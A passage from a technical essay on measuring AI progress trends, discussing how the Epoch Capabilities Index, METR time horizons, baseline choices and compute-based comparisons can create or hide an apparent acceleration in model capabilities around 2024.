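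Claude 3.5 Sonnet and GPT-5 have no error bars because every draw puts them at exactly 130 and 150. The uncertainty about the distance between them appears instead in the intervals of all the other models. Claude 3.5 Sonnet came out in June 2024 and GPT-5 in August 2025, so a rate of progress for 2024–2025 calculated from these two models would seem to have no error. To get a valid interval for a slope ratio, an analyst should calculate the ratio separately in every draw.

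### Difficulty from single questions or from human working time

The ECI treats a whole benchmark as one item with one difficulty. Its formula comes from item response theory, a branch of educational testing that normally gives every question its own difficulty. Epoch AI has also built a mathematics index that rates questions individually. Such an index can handle a test that mixes school exercises with olympiad problems, which no single S-curve describes well. But it requires a record of every answer, which is unavailable for many benchmarks. A bend in a mathematics index also may not extend to other skills.

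This index differs from the mathematics version of the ECI, which uses average scores on the mathematics benchmarks within the general index. A model that scores 160 on the mathematics version and 155 on the general ECI does as well on mathematics as a typical model with a general ECI of 160.

METR measures difficulty in human working time. It asks skilled people to attempt a set of mostly software tasks and records how long they take. AI models then attempt the same tasks, and METR fits an S-curve to each model's results:

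chance of success = σ(β(ln h − ln t))

Here t is the time a human takes to complete a task, β is the steepness of the curve, and h is the time horizon, the task length at which the model has a 50% chance of success. If every doubling of task length lowers a model's log-odds of success by 0.7, a model with a one-hour horizon completes 67% of half-hour tasks and 33% of two-hour tasks. The equation closely resembles the Rosetta formula, but task difficulty is based on human completion times rather than on the scores of other AI models.

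Those human times are uncertain. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, points out that METR uses the average time of successful attempts and treats it as exact. Where nobody succeeded, METR relies on an estimate. Accounting for failed attempts raised the horizons by 28 to 47%, and a systematic error as large as the differences between people would change them by a factor of 2.3.

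The doubling time, however, changed by less than 10% in every variation. If all the human times are too short by the same factor, every horizon is too short by that factor, and the growth rate is unaffected. An error that grows with task length would be more serious, and ErnestScribbler could not test for one. If METR gave the harder tasks to stronger people, the recorded times for those tasks are too short for a typical worker. The horizons of recent models would then be too low, and the trend would seem to rise more slowly than it did.

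### How well the index predicts time horizons

Ho and colleagues checked their scale against METR's. They fitted a straight line between capability and the logarithm of the time horizon on about 60% of the models that had both, and tested it on the rest. The R² was 0.85, which means that the line accounted for about 85% of the variation in log time horizon. The fitted relation is:

time horizon in minutes = e^(3.69C − 4.58)

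It gives about 4 minutes for GPT-4 and 3 hours for GPT-5.

Most single benchmarks did worse. The log-odds of GPQA Diamond scores gave an R² of 0.75, and the median across the 18 benchmarks with enough data was 0.62. FrontierMath reached 0.97, but from only about ten models, and a high R² is easy to get with so few.

This is good evidence that the index orders models sensibly and spaces them roughly sensibly. It is weaker evidence about a break, since any two measures that rise over the same years will be strongly correlated. Both measures show faster growth from 2024, but the Effective Altruism Forum post *General capability and capabilities generally have no good y* raises the possibility that this may be unrelated to general ability, because people choose benchmarks with current models in mind. METR's human times offer some protection against this, but not if developers trained their models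 heavily on software tasks like METR's.

### Weak links at both ends of the scale

Few models released before 2023 share enough benchmarks with later ones, so Ho and colleagues left the earlier years out of their main analysis. Adding about 100 earlier scores lowered the average rate from 0.55 to 0.42 units a year. With these scores included, GPT-4 was about 0.6 units above GPT-3, and GPT-5 was about 1 unit above GPT-4, although many people had found the first improvement more impressive. Ho and colleagues suggest sparse data may be partly responsible.

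An error in these early links could make the early trend too steep or too flat, but too flat is more likely. GPT-4 scored near the top of many older tests. If flawed questions held its scores down, the fit placed GPT-4 too close to GPT-3, as happened with Bridge and Old in the example above. Any later acceleration would then look larger than it was.

At the other end, new benchmarks often have only very low scores, which lie on the flat part of the S-curve. Suppose models with capabilities of 2.0 and 2.2 score 1% and 2% on a new test. The curve through those points has a difficulty of 3.3. If the second model scores 1.5% instead, the difficulty is 4.2. That half-point change in score moves the difficulty by more than a year and a half of progress at the Rosetta rate. When the difficulty is too high, the first model to do well on the test gets too high a capability, and the trend seems to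 jump. Refitting with later results may correct the difficulty and shrink the jump.

The strongest models have the opposite problem, because most tests are too easy for them. In *The Epoch Brief*, Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (November 2026) reported a record ECI of 174 for Claude Fable 5.2. With the slopes given earlier, a model at that level should score about 99.8% on ARC-AGI, and one more ECI point would add only about 0.05 percentage points. At an ECI of 145, one more point would add about 5 percentage points. The LessWrong post *A benchmark is a sensor* calculates this kind of sensitivity for several benchmarks, using their noise as well as their slope and difficulty. According to the notes *Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, Anthropic's version of the index also had too few tests hard enough for Claude Mythos Preview.

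When a combined index includes few hard tests, flawed questions can create a false slowdown in it too, because its formula has a ceiling of 100%. The estimated capabilities of the best models then bunch together until someone adds a harder benchmark.

### Which benchmarks the index contains

Splitting a benchmark in two gives it double weight, even though the questions and answers stay the same. Suppose three equally informative benchmarks put a new model 6, 2 and 2 points ahead of an old one. The average lead is 3.3 points. If someone divides the first benchmark into two similar halves, the average rises to 4. Splitting a mathematics test would exaggerate a jump led by mathematics, and splitting an old trivia test would hide part of it. A question-level index avoids this problem because each question counts once, no matter which benchmark it belongs to.

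The overall mix of benchmarks matters for the same reason. Ho and colleagues think their collection probably leans towards mathematics and reasoning. Of the five benchmarks Epoch AI ran itself for the paper, three test mathematics, one tests programming and one tests science. Reasoning models made some of their largest gains in these fields, so the mix probably makes the change in 2024 look larger than it would on a broader range of work.

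Ho and colleagues tested the effect of benchmark selection by refitting the index 100 times with random subsets of the benchmarks. The median rate was 0.54 units a year, and 95% of the results were between 0.43 and 0.64. The overall rate therefore doesn't depend on a few benchmarks, but subsets of a collection that leans towards mathematics will usually lean the same way.

Developers may also train for the tests they expect to be judged on. To test this, Ho and colleagues compared 9 recent benchmarks that leading developers report with 10 that they don't. Models scored 0.12 units higher on the reported ones, which is about two and a half months of progress at the Rosetta rate. Random divisions of the benchmarks often produced gaps nearly as large, so the result is compatible with no effect. If such training became more common over time, progress would appear to speed up.

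### One number for several skills

An index with one number per model assumes that a model better at one thing is better at everything. The errors in the Rosetta fit show where that assumption fails. Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than predicted on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software, while several Claude models did worse than predicted on GeoBench, a test of identifying where a photograph was taken. Gemini models tended to do the reverse.

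Greg Burnham of Epoch AI found a similar pattern in 2025 by looking for the main directions in which models' scores differ. The largest was general capability, much as in the Rosetta index. Burnham called the second "Claudiness", because Claude models often combine strong coding with weak vision and mathematics.

The General-Purpose AI Policy Lab (2026), in *A four axis Bayesian Epoch Capabilities Index*, gave each model separate scores for four abilities: abstract puzzles, scientific knowledge, long practical tasks and older question-answering tests. The four scores predicted left-out results much better than a single score did. But the comparison included human test-takers, who find easy some puzzles that AI models find hard, so part of the improvement may come from differences between people and machines. The four-axis version also needed extra assumptions to settle on one set of skills,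 because only 6% of the table of scores was filled in. Even with those assumptions, four of the ten runs placed the human groups and some older models differently.

The eight benchmarks that most clearly define the older question-answering skill have no results from models released after mid-2024, which is the most worrying finding for judging whether the trend broke. Much of the evidence about earlier models therefore comes from tests of recalled knowledge, while the evidence about later ones comes from mathematics, coding and long tasks. If models improved quickly at those tasks and slowly at the older ones, a single index could show faster general progress from 2024 only because the tests had changed. Running current models on the old benchmarks would help little where scores are already near the ceiling, so it would be more useful to run old models on the new ones, if they can score above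 zero.

### The logistic curve is built in

Using an index does not avoid the choice between accuracy and log-odds. Rearranging the formula shows how the index turns a score p into a capability:

C = D + ln(p ÷ (1 − p)) ÷ α

On any one benchmark, a model's capability is the log-odds of its score, rescaled by the benchmark's slope and shifted by the benchmark's difficulty. The index combines these values, which may differ across benchmarks, into one estimate.

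Ho and colleagues also fitted a straight line as an alternative to the S-curve. It did about as well, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864 for the S-curve. The two still space models differently, because on a single benchmark the straight line is equivalent to using raw accuracy. The difference matters most for the earliest and latest models, whose scores are often close to 0% or 100%.

Someone could double the length of the ECI scale between 140 and 150 and redraw each benchmark's curve to match. Every predicted score would stay the same, but progress through that range would look twice as fast. The assumption that all benchmarks follow the same logistic shape rules this out. Epoch AI describes the scale as linear, so a 10-point gain should in theory be equally impressive anywhere on it, but that is true only if the assumption holds.

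An analyst who finds a bend in the ECI can check it by refitting the index with a straight line in place of the S-curve. If the bend disappears, it depended on how the S-curve spaces the models.

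## Choosing which earlier models set the baseline

A speed-up is the rate of progress after some date divided by the rate before it. Analysts usually estimate the later rate from many well-tested models, but they have only a handful for the earlier rate and must decide which of those to count. In one published table of ECI values, progress after April 2024 looks 1.7, 4 or 12 times as fast as before, depending on which of three reasonable starting points the analyst chooses.

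### Benchmarks younger than the trend

Most of the benchmarks on which reasoning models did especially well have hardly any results from before 2024. GPQA Diamond dates from November 2023, SWE-bench Verified from August 2024 and OTIS Mock AIME from December 2024. Any point on a chart dated before the benchmark's release is an older model tested later, including o1-preview on OTIS Mock AIME. MATH Level 5 is an exception, since it is the hardest part of a set of competition math problems published in 2021.

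Testing old models later is difficult. When METR (2026) released a larger task suite, it re-estimated time horizons for only 14 of 33 models. Some of the others were no longer available, some had never been near the frontier, and testing GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5 would have required major changes to the software that lets models use tools. That software also affects the results. On the same tasks, METR estimated GPT-4o's horizon at 9.2 minutes in its old system and 6.0 minutes in its new one.

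The new suite also changed the baseline. It lowered the estimated horizons of two versions of GPT-4 by 35% and 57%, and raised GPT-5's by 55%. All three changes make the trend steeper, although the models were the same.

The way a benchmark is built can also produce a bend in the trend. Kwa, West and colleagues (2025), in *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks*, point out that benchmark designers often select tasks that current models struggle with. The designers of HellaSwag and Humanity's Last Exam, for example, filtered out questions that the best models of the time could answer. Models released before such a test therefore score low on it, and scores can only start to climb afterwards. If a team had built a test this way in the summer of 2024, the climb would have begun just as reasoning models appeared, whether or not general progress had sped up.

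A short record can hide a break as well as make one appear. An index that Epoch AI built from WeirdML showed no acceleration, but it had only about a year of results from before reasoning models. Epoch AI also tested how well trends forecast later scores. It wanted at least four or five data points before the first forecast, so it had to wait until September 2024, the month o1-preview came out, for its mathematics index and until January 2025 for WeirdML.

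### Three baselines from one table

The ECI goes further back, with Epoch AI publishing values for 149 models released between December 2021 and December 2025. These values come from an older data release than the one used earlier for o1-preview, so some differ slightly.

GPT-4 Turbo, released on April 9, 2024 with an ECI of 127.3, is a natural dividing point because Epoch AI's fitted breakpoint falls one day earlier. From there to Gemini 3 Pro, released in November 2025 with an ECI of 154.0, the frontier rose 26.7 points in 1.61 years, or 16.6 points a year. The next table compares this rate with three earlier ones. Each rate is calculated from its two endpoints alone and ignores the models in between.

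| First model in the baseline | Release | ECI | Error bar | Rise per year to GPT-4 Turbo | Speed-up afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gopher | December 2021 | 104.0 | 82.3–109.5 | 9.9 | 1.7 times |
| GPT-3.5 | March 2022 | 118.6 | 104.3–122.2 | 4.2 | 4.0 times |
| GPT-4 | March 2023 | 125.8 | 114.6–132.7 | 1.4 | 12 times |

The error bars are wide enough to change the conclusion. Varying only the starting model's score within its error bar gives a speed-up of 0.9 (a slight slowdown) to 2.2 from the Gopher baseline, and 1.5 to 6.8 from GPT-3.5. From GPT-4, the range starts at 1.4 and has no upper limit, because at the top of its error bar GPT-4 scores higher than GPT-4 Turbo and the old trend slopes downwards. A speed-up of about two is compatible with all three baselines. This is only a rough check, since errors in the ECI are partly shared between models and the three baselines cover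 different periods.

GPT-4 Turbo's value affects both slopes, because it ends the old one and begins the new one. If it were one point higher, the speed-up measured from GPT-4 would fall from 12 to 7, while the speed-up measured from Gopher would fall only from 1.7 to 1.5. Short baselines are much more sensitive to such errors because they cover so little progress.

Even the long baseline depends on the single model it starts from. Google's GLaM appeared five days after Gopher and has an ECI of 109.0. Starting from GLaM instead of Gopher lowers the earlier rate from 9.9 to 7.9 points a year and raises the speed-up to 2.1.

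### GPT-4's early lead and the quiet year after it

Nearly 15 of the 23 points gained between Gopher and GPT-4 Turbo came in the 97 days between Gopher and GPT-3.5. That is about 55 points a year, more than three times the rate after April 2024, but it is weak evidence because benchmark scores from before 2023 are sparse. Epoch AI normally leaves those years out. It relaxed its rules here but went back only to December 2021, because it had only two data points for 2019 and 2020. The longest baseline therefore starts there because earlier data is scarce, not because the technology reached a turning point.

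GPT-4 then raised the frontier by 7.2 points in March 2023. No model in the table beat it for almost a year, until Claude 3 Opus did so by 0.8 points. A baseline that starts with GPT-3.5 includes both GPT-4's gain and the slow period after it, while one that starts with GPT-4 leaves out the gain, which is why the old trend looks almost flat.

METR's time horizons, like the ECI, rose little in the year after GPT-4. In the METR data that Epoch AI reproduces, GPT-4 has a time horizon of 5.4 minutes, and GPT-4 Turbo, 13 months later, has one of 6.6 minutes. If the horizon had doubled every 196 days, METR's long-run rate, it would have reached 21 minutes. A November 2023 version of GPT-4 did somewhat better, at 8.6 minutes, but on METR's newer suite its horizon is 3.6 minutes, compared with 3.5 for the original GPT-4.

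The size of that year's gain is less certain. The table lists a June 2023 version of GPT-4 at 121.9, about 4 points below the March version. That gap is larger than the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-4 Turbo. If the lower value were right for the March version too, the old trend would be a gain of 5.0 points a year, and the speed-up would be 3.3-fold instead of 12-fold.

The GPT-4 baseline may still suit someone who wants to know what changed when reasoning models arrived, because it reflects the slow pace just before them. But one year between major releases is a small sample. Leaps and pauses alternated before 2024 too, and a baseline that contains only a pause will make almost any later progress look like a break.

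### Frontier models or all models

An analyst could fit the trend line to all models instead of only the frontier models used so far. This uses far more data and depends less on any one release, but the mix of models changes over time. In Epoch AI's table, more than a dozen models from 2023 score below 100, most of them small models with publicly available weights, while no model from 2025 scores below 129. If the smallest recent models are missing because nobody ran enough benchmarks on them, the average rises partly because weak models dropped out of the table.

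The frontier has the opposite weakness of favouring lucky scores. A model whose ability is overestimated by 3 points can set a record that better models released later may fail to beat. This error becomes more likely as more models score near the top.

Epoch AI prepared its data in four ways to see whether choices like these affected its conclusions:

- Frontier on release: one data point for each model that beat all earlier ones.
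- Named releases: the main numbered models from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, without minor variants.
- Daily maximum: one data point per day, equal to the best score available on that day.
- Daily interpolated: also one per day, but on a straight line between one record and the next.

The last two treat the time between releases differently, and this is where more frequent releases can look like faster progress. Suppose a developer's best internal model improves by exactly 10 points a year, and the developer releases it once a year for two years, then every three months.

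| | Best internal model at start of year | Average daily maximum | Average daily interpolated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Year 1 | 100 | 100 | 105 |
| Year 2 | 110 | 110 | 115 |
| Year 3 (quarterly releases) | 120 | 123.75 | 125 |
| Year 4 (quarterly releases) | 130 | 133.75 | 135 |

The average daily maximum rises by 10 points, then 13.75, then 10 again. Yearly releases leave the public with a model that is six months out of date on average, and quarterly releases cut that delay to six weeks. The public catches up in year 3, which causes the larger rise and looks like a burst of progress on a chart unless the scores are interpolated.

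Choosing models that were at the frontier on release avoids this problem, but it gives more weight to periods with many such releases. In the example, the line would be fitted to one data point from each of the first two years and four from each of the next two, so it would mostly follow the later period.

Records became more frequent. No model in the table beat GPT-4 for 352 days, and then twelve models set new records in less than 21 months. Epoch AI nevertheless found that its main conclusions held for all four kinds of data. The pace of releases therefore can't explain the whole speed-up, although it can change the estimated size.

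### One developer or the whole field

The frontier's slope can differ from that of every individual company. The ECI table lets us compare three developers, again using slopes drawn between endpoints. The dividing point for each company is a leading model it released in the first half of 2024.

| Developer | Models | Points per year before | Points per year after | Speed-up |
|---|---|---|---|---|
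| OpenAI | GPT-4, GPT-4 Turbo, GPT-5.2 | 1.4 | 14.8 | 11 times |
| Google | PaLM, Gemini 1.5 Pro, Gemini 3 Pro | 8.3 | 14.6 | 1.8 times |
| Anthropic | Claude 2, Claude 3 Opus, Claude Opus 4.5 | 11.6 | 13.5 | 1.2 times |

After early 2024, the three companies improved at nearly the same rate, so almost all the difference between their speed-ups comes from the baselines. OpenAI had just made a large gain with GPT-4 and then paused. If its baseline starts with GPT-3.5, its speed-up drops from 11 times to about 3.6. Anthropic was catching up, and gained 7.4 points between July 2023 and February 2024 but raised the frontier by no more than a point. Its baseline is also short, and it is uncertain because the error bar for Claude 2 runs from 106 to 125.5.

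A baseline of models from the whole field is the right choice for measuring how quickly the best available AI improved. A company's own earlier models are a better baseline for judging whether a change inside that company sped up its progress, because rivals' releases can't affect the result. But a company that starts far behind can improve quickly by adopting methods others have already shown to work, so its earlier rate of improvement may be a poor guide to how hard new progress was.

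METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) put Anthropic's progress at roughly twice its rate from March 2024 to October 2025, with an interval of about 1.3 to 3, according to Mowshowitz's summary in *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026). That baseline already includes reasoning models, so "twice as fast" is a much stronger claim than it would be against a baseline from 2022 or 2023. Outsiders can't fully check the estimate because Anthropic redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative.

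### METR's doubling times by window

The time horizon series begins in 2019, giving it a longer record than most benchmarks, because METR included tasks short enough for models as weak as GPT-2. Kwa and colleagues wrote 66 tasks that take a person between 1 and 30 seconds, all before seeing how any model performed on them.

METR reports the doubling time for three windows and two versions of its task suite. Its intervals are in brackets, but it gives none for the windows that begin in 2024.

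| Models released from | Old suite, 170 tasks | New suite, 228 tasks |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days, using old estimates for models before 2023 |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

METR describes the trend over the longest window as a doubling every seven months. On the new suite, the horizon doubled about every four months from 2023 onward and every three months from 2024 onward. These rates multiply the horizon by about 3.6, 7 and 17 per year. The choice of window matters far more than the uncertainty in human completion times, which changed the doubling time by less than 10% in ErnestScribbler's reanalysis.

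The doubling time is 196 days for the trend from 2019 and 89 days for the later trend, a ratio of 2.2. This ratio understates the speed-up between the two periods because the trend from 2019 includes the fast growth of 2024 and 2025. A fair comparison uses windows that don't overlap. With endpoints from the old suite, the horizon doubled about every 220 days from GPT-2 to GPT-4 Turbo and every 109 days from GPT-4 Turbo to Claude Opus 4.5, a speed-up of 2 times. On the same suite, the speed-up is 1.8 times for the overlapping windows.

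The result depends on the last model in the window as well as the first. In March 2025, Kwa and colleagues found that growth since 2023, measured without the shortest tasks, was within 11% of growth since 2019. They said only that the trend might have accelerated in 2024. METR's *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Tasks* (2025), a post on the same research, added that recent trends might predict future performance better than trends from before 2024. Once another ten months of models were included, there was a clear gap in growth between the windows.

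Estimates for single years are even more sensitive to the baseline. Greenblatt put the doubling time at about 210 days historically, 185 in 2024 and 135 in the first part of 2025. METR's figure for 2024 and 2025 together, 109 days on the old suite, is shorter than Greenblatt's figure for either year, probably because it leaves out most of the months without progress that Greenblatt's 2024 figure includes. The horizon doubled every 185 days from the November 2023 version of GPT-4 (8.6 minutes) to o1 in December 2024 (39 minutes), but every 98 days counting from GPT-4 Turbo in April 2024 (6.6 minutes).

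A doubling may also represent different amounts of progress at different task lengths. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reanalysed METR's results for 26 models and estimated how difficult each task was for AI. Difficulty rose steadily with human working time over most of the range, but barely changed between 2 and 30 minutes. Going from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

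The frontier crossed most of that easy stretch in 2024, between GPT-4 Turbo and o1, so some of the rapid growth measured from GPT-4 or later may overstate the gain in ability. The growth in 2025, from 39 minutes to almost 5 hours, lies outside that stretch and is harder to dismiss. Nguyen and Fithian don't dispute that horizons grew exponentially.

Extending the windows through 2026 is difficult because the newest values are so uncertain. In *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, Cotra gives a 95% interval of 5.3 to 66 hours for Claude Opus 4.6's estimated horizon of 12 hours. o3, released about ten months earlier, has a horizon of 2 hours on the new suite, so an increase to 12 hours implies a doubling every 115 days. The lower end of the interval implies a doubling about every 210 days and the upper end about every 60, so one uncertain model at the end of a short window can make the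 trend look like a return to the long-run pace or a dramatic acceleration.

According to METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, measurements above 16 hours are unreliable with the current tasks. METR also warns against treating its results as a complete record of the most capable models, and lists Claude Opus 4.7 and GPT-5.5 among those without an estimate. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, November 2026) reports that abilities relevant to AI research are improving fast but getting harder to measure.

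### Fixing the window before calculating the slope

Changing where the baseline starts can change the speed-up from 1.7 times to 12 times, so an analyst should choose the starting point for a reason unrelated to the result and write that reason down before calculating anything. The analyst could make the baseline period as long as the recent one, require a minimum number of benchmark scores per model, or start from an event that matters for the question, such as the first release of a certain kind of system.

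*AI is dramatically accelerating AI research right now* (Cotra, 2026) describes a baseline of this last kind in Anthropic's safety policy, which compares current progress with the fastest sustained rate from before AI contributed much to AI research. Using the fastest earlier rate also prevents a year of slow progress from inflating the result.

A sensible rule for excluding data can still leave an unrepresentative baseline period. Epoch AI usually leaves out the sparse data from before 2023. Applied to the table above, that rule makes GPT-4 the first frontier model and produces the largest of the three speed-ups. Epoch AI says that leaving out the earlier models does not substantially change its conclusions. This is true of the direction of the change, but the size of the speed-up between endpoints depends heavily on whether those models are included.

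The analyst should therefore report at least two other windows, preferably one longer and one shorter, with the same dividing point, last model and data release in each. Moving the start by one model in each direction also helps, and would have revealed the five-point gap between Gopher and GLaM.

For the ECI, a reasonable main choice is to compare periods of equal length before and after GPT-4 Turbo. Gemini 3 Pro came 588 days after GPT-4 Turbo, and 588 days before GPT-4 Turbo the best model in the table was GPT-3.5. From that earlier date to GPT-4 Turbo, the frontier rose by 5.4 points a year, and progress afterwards was 3.1 times as fast. The report would give that ratio first, then the ratios for baselines starting at Gopher (1.7) and GPT-4 (12), with the error bars of all three starting models.

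## Release date or compute on the horizontal axis

All the speed-ups in the previous section measure progress per year. An analyst can also plot the same scores against training compute, the number of arithmetic operations used to train each model, or inference compute, the number used to produce each answer. Plotting scores by release date shows how fast the best available AI improved, whatever the cause. Plotting them against training compute shows whether models did better than the size of their training runs would predict. Plotting them against inference compute, or its cost, helps to show whether developers got higher scores by using more compute per answer.

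The same models can show a break on one horizontal axis and none on the other. Suppose developers triple their training compute every year for two years and then raise it ninefold every year, without improving their methods. Capability tends to rise by a fixed amount with each tripling, and a ninefold increase is two triplings, so progress per year doubles. The trend breaks when the models are plotted by release date, but they all lie on one straight line when plotted by compute on a log scale. The opposite can happen if developers stop enlarging their training runs just as they find a better method. Progress per year may then stay the same while scores jump above the earlier compute trend.

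### Separating better methods from bigger training runs

Ho and colleagues relate a model's capability on the Rosetta scale, C, to its training compute, F, with one equation:

C = k·ln F + b

Here k measures how much capability rises with compute, and b measures the quality of the method, including the algorithms and the training data. With the average estimate of k, 0.168, multiplying compute by ten adds 0.39 units of capability, and doubling it adds 0.12.

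On a chart with a logarithmic compute axis, models made with the same method lie on a straight line with slope k. A better method has a higher b, so its models lie on a parallel line further up. The vertical gap between the lines is the capability gained at the same compute, and the horizontal gap is the compute saved at the same capability. If b rises by Δb, the old method needs e^(Δb/k) times as much compute to match the new one, so a rise of 0.3 means it needs about six times as much.

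Estimating k requires models that differ in compute but not in method. Ho and colleagues had enough data for three families of such models, all from Meta, with four models in each.

| Family | k | Capability gained from ten times the compute | Yearly improvement in compute efficiency (95% interval) |
|---|---|---|---|
| LLaMA | 0.18 | 0.41 | 5× (2–10) |
| LLaMA 2 | 0.20 | 0.46 | 4× (1–10) |
| LLaMA 3.1 | 0.12 | 0.28 | 20× (7–50) |

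Among frontier models, b rose by about 0.3 units a year, so the compute needed for a given capability fell about sixfold each year. The intervals for this factor run from 1, which means no improvement, to 50. The high end comes from the LLaMA 3.1 family, whose k is small, so less of the progress is attributed to compute and more to better methods. Ho and colleagues were suspicious of that family's result but had no strong reason to exclude it.

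Other ways of measuring the improvement give higher figures. When Ho and colleagues followed the models with the highest b at each date, instead of the most capable ones, the central estimate rose to ninefold a year. For each level of capability, MIRI's *Catch-Up Algorithmic Progress Might Actually be 60× per Year* uses the model that reached it with the least compute. That measures how little compute developers need to match a level someone else may have reached before, which is easier than reaching it first.

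A single line drawn through every model on a compute chart doesn't give a usable k, because newer models usually have both more compute and better methods. The line's slope therefore includes some of the gains from better methods. An analyst who uses this line as the old trend will underestimate how much methods improved.

The equation allows a rough test of whether bigger training runs could explain the change in 2024. Epoch AI's *How far can reasoning models scale* puts growth in training compute at about fourfold a year, which adds 0.23 units of capability a year if k is 0.168. Ho and colleagues found that the frontier's rate of progress rose from 0.35 to 0.69 units a year in 2024. For compute alone to produce that increase, it would have had to grow about 30-fold a year instead of fourfold. With the highest k in the table, 0.20, the required growth would still be 22-fold a year.

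The weak point is the assumption that k stays the same. A new method might help large training runs more than small ones, which would raise k as well as b. Ho and colleagues did not have enough data to test this. Their three model families also predate reasoning training at Meta, so their estimate of k uses no data from models like o1.

Before reasoning models, researchers used compute mainly to forecast scores. Owen found in 2024 that benchmark performance was moderately predictable from training compute, and Ruan, Maddison and Hashimoto found that a few underlying abilities rose linearly with the logarithm of compute within some model families. Schaeffer and colleagues added that predictability depends on how a benchmark measures success. These results describe a period when developers improved models largely by enlarging the training run. They are a useful baseline, but a forecast based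 on compute alone cannot account for a change in method.

### From GPT-4o to o1

On the Rosetta scale, GPT-4o has a capability of 1.77 and o1 has 2.28, a gain of 0.51 units. OpenAI released them on May 13 and December 17, 2024, about seven months apart. At the earlier rate of 0.35 units a year, that gain would have taken 17 months. At 0.55 units a year, the average rate from 2023 to 2025, it would have taken 11 months, but that average includes the fast growth after o1. If GPT-4o was on the trend line when it came out, o1 was 10 months ahead of the slower trend and 4 months ahead of the faster one.

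The compute axis makes the same gain look much larger. If OpenAI made GPT-4o and o1 from the same pretrained base model, and reinforcement learning added little compute, then F hardly changed and nearly all of the gain came from b. Matching o1's performance using GPT-4o's method would then have taken e^(0.51/0.168), or about 21 times, as much training compute. This multiple ranges from 13 if k is 0.20 to 70 if k is 0.12.

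OpenAI has since released pretraining losses for its models in *Perplexity and Intelligence* (Pachocki, 2026). Pretraining loss measures how poorly a model predicts unseen text before reinforcement learning. A Chinese news article, 机器之心's *Anthropic罕见公开损失曲线，曝光3代超强内部模型* (2026), reports a loss of about 0.904 for both GPT-4o and o1. The two losses would be equal if the models shared a base model.

Similar losses don't prove that two models share a base model, because different base models can also have similar losses. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Shares Perplexity As Measure of Intelligence*, points out that OpenAI's figures show little difference between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, released almost three years apart. Equal losses also don't guarantee equal compute, since a more efficient method can reach the same loss with a smaller training run. If o1 started from a newer base that took less compute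 to train, the true efficiency gain was more than 21-fold. If reinforcement learning added a fifth to o1's total compute, the gain was about 17-fold.

Nobody trained a GPT-4o with 21 times the compute, so the 21-fold figure relies on extending a straight line well beyond the models behind it. The nearest real comparison is GPT-4.5, a larger OpenAI model without reasoning training, released in February 2025. Its capability is 2.09, or 0.32 units above GPT-4o, which the same formula equates to about seven times the compute. That gain is less than two-thirds of the one o1 had achieved two months earlier.

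### Other pairs of models

The gain from GPT-4o to o1 is unusually large. The next table applies the same formula to three pairs in Epoch AI's ECI data, with about 24 ECI points equal to one Rosetta unit. The last two columns show how much more compute the earlier method would have needed, assuming the two models in each pair used the same amount.

| Earlier model | Reasoning model | Gain in ECI | Equivalent compute, k = 0.168 | Range for k from 0.20 to 0.12 |
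|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o (May 2024) | o1 | 14.0 | 33× | 19–132× |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet (October 2024) | Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 7.5 | 7× | 5–14× |
| DeepSeek-V3 (March 2025) | DeepSeek-R1 | 2.8 | 2× | 1.8–2.7× |

The estimate for o1 rises from 21-fold to 33-fold because the two models are slightly further apart in this version of the index. The compute estimate depends exponentially on the index, so a small revision in capability produces a large revision in compute. These multiples are therefore much less reliable than the index values they are calculated from.

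The pair from the Chinese company DeepSeek is a less clean comparison than it should be, because Epoch AI's table lists a version of V3 revised in March 2025, two months after R1's release. DeepSeek publishes its models' weights and describes how it trained them. It made R1 by training V3's base model further, mainly with reinforcement learning, and released it in January 2025, less than a month after the original V3. If the revised V3 was better than the original, as revisions usually are, the gain from the original to R1 was larger than 2.8 points. The error bars also overlap, running from 131.6 to 139.2 for the revised V3 and from 135.2 to 141.2 for R1.

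Extra compute makes little difference to this pair. If reinforcement learning added a fifth to V3's training compute, the equivalent gain would fall from 2 times to 1.7 times. The uncertainty in the two scores matters far more. DeepSeek's later work is another reason for caution. A May 2025 version of R1 scores 141.7, 2.4 points above the original, so almost half of the gap between V3 and that version came from improving a reasoning model rather than from turning an ordinary model into one.

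### The compute-equivalent gain from reasoning training

The multiples in the table are rough versions of the compute-equivalent gain, which *AI capabilities can be significantly improved without expensive retraining* (2023) defines. Researchers measure the performance of a model trained with compute C, with and without an improvement, then estimate the compute C′ that would have produced the higher performance without it. The gain is C′ ÷ C. It allows comparisons between benchmarks with different units, but it depends on the model family and the scale at which researchers measure it.

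Anson Ho and Arden Berg applied the idea to reasoning training in Epoch AI's *Quantifying the algorithmic improvement from reasoning models* (2025). They compared models that had reasoning training with similar models without it and found fairly strong evidence of a very large improvement, at least on some benchmarks. They call their estimates highly uncertain because they had little data and some models may have seen benchmark questions in training.

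Their choice of pairs is also open to argument. Claude 3.7 Sonnet, for instance, may not simply be Claude 3.5 Sonnet with reasoning training added. According to 机器之心, the loss figures that Anthropic published in December 2026 are 0.279 for Claude 3.5 Sonnet, its October 2024 update and Claude 3.7 Sonnet, while the three models score 130, 132.9 and 140.5 on Anthropic's own version of the ECI. The October update had no separate reasoning mode but still gained almost 3 points. Comparing Claude 3.7 Sonnet with the original June 2024 model would credit that gain to reasoning training too.

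*The nature of LLM algorithmic progress (v2)* raises a more basic objection by classing reinforcement learning among changes that are important but not really quantifiable as efficiency. This seems right for tasks that models without reasoning training can't do at any affordable size. If scores on such a task stay near zero however large the training run, C′ has no meaningful value. For an index of many benchmarks, the calculation always produces a number, but only because the index is built on the assumption that capability continues to rise in a straight line.

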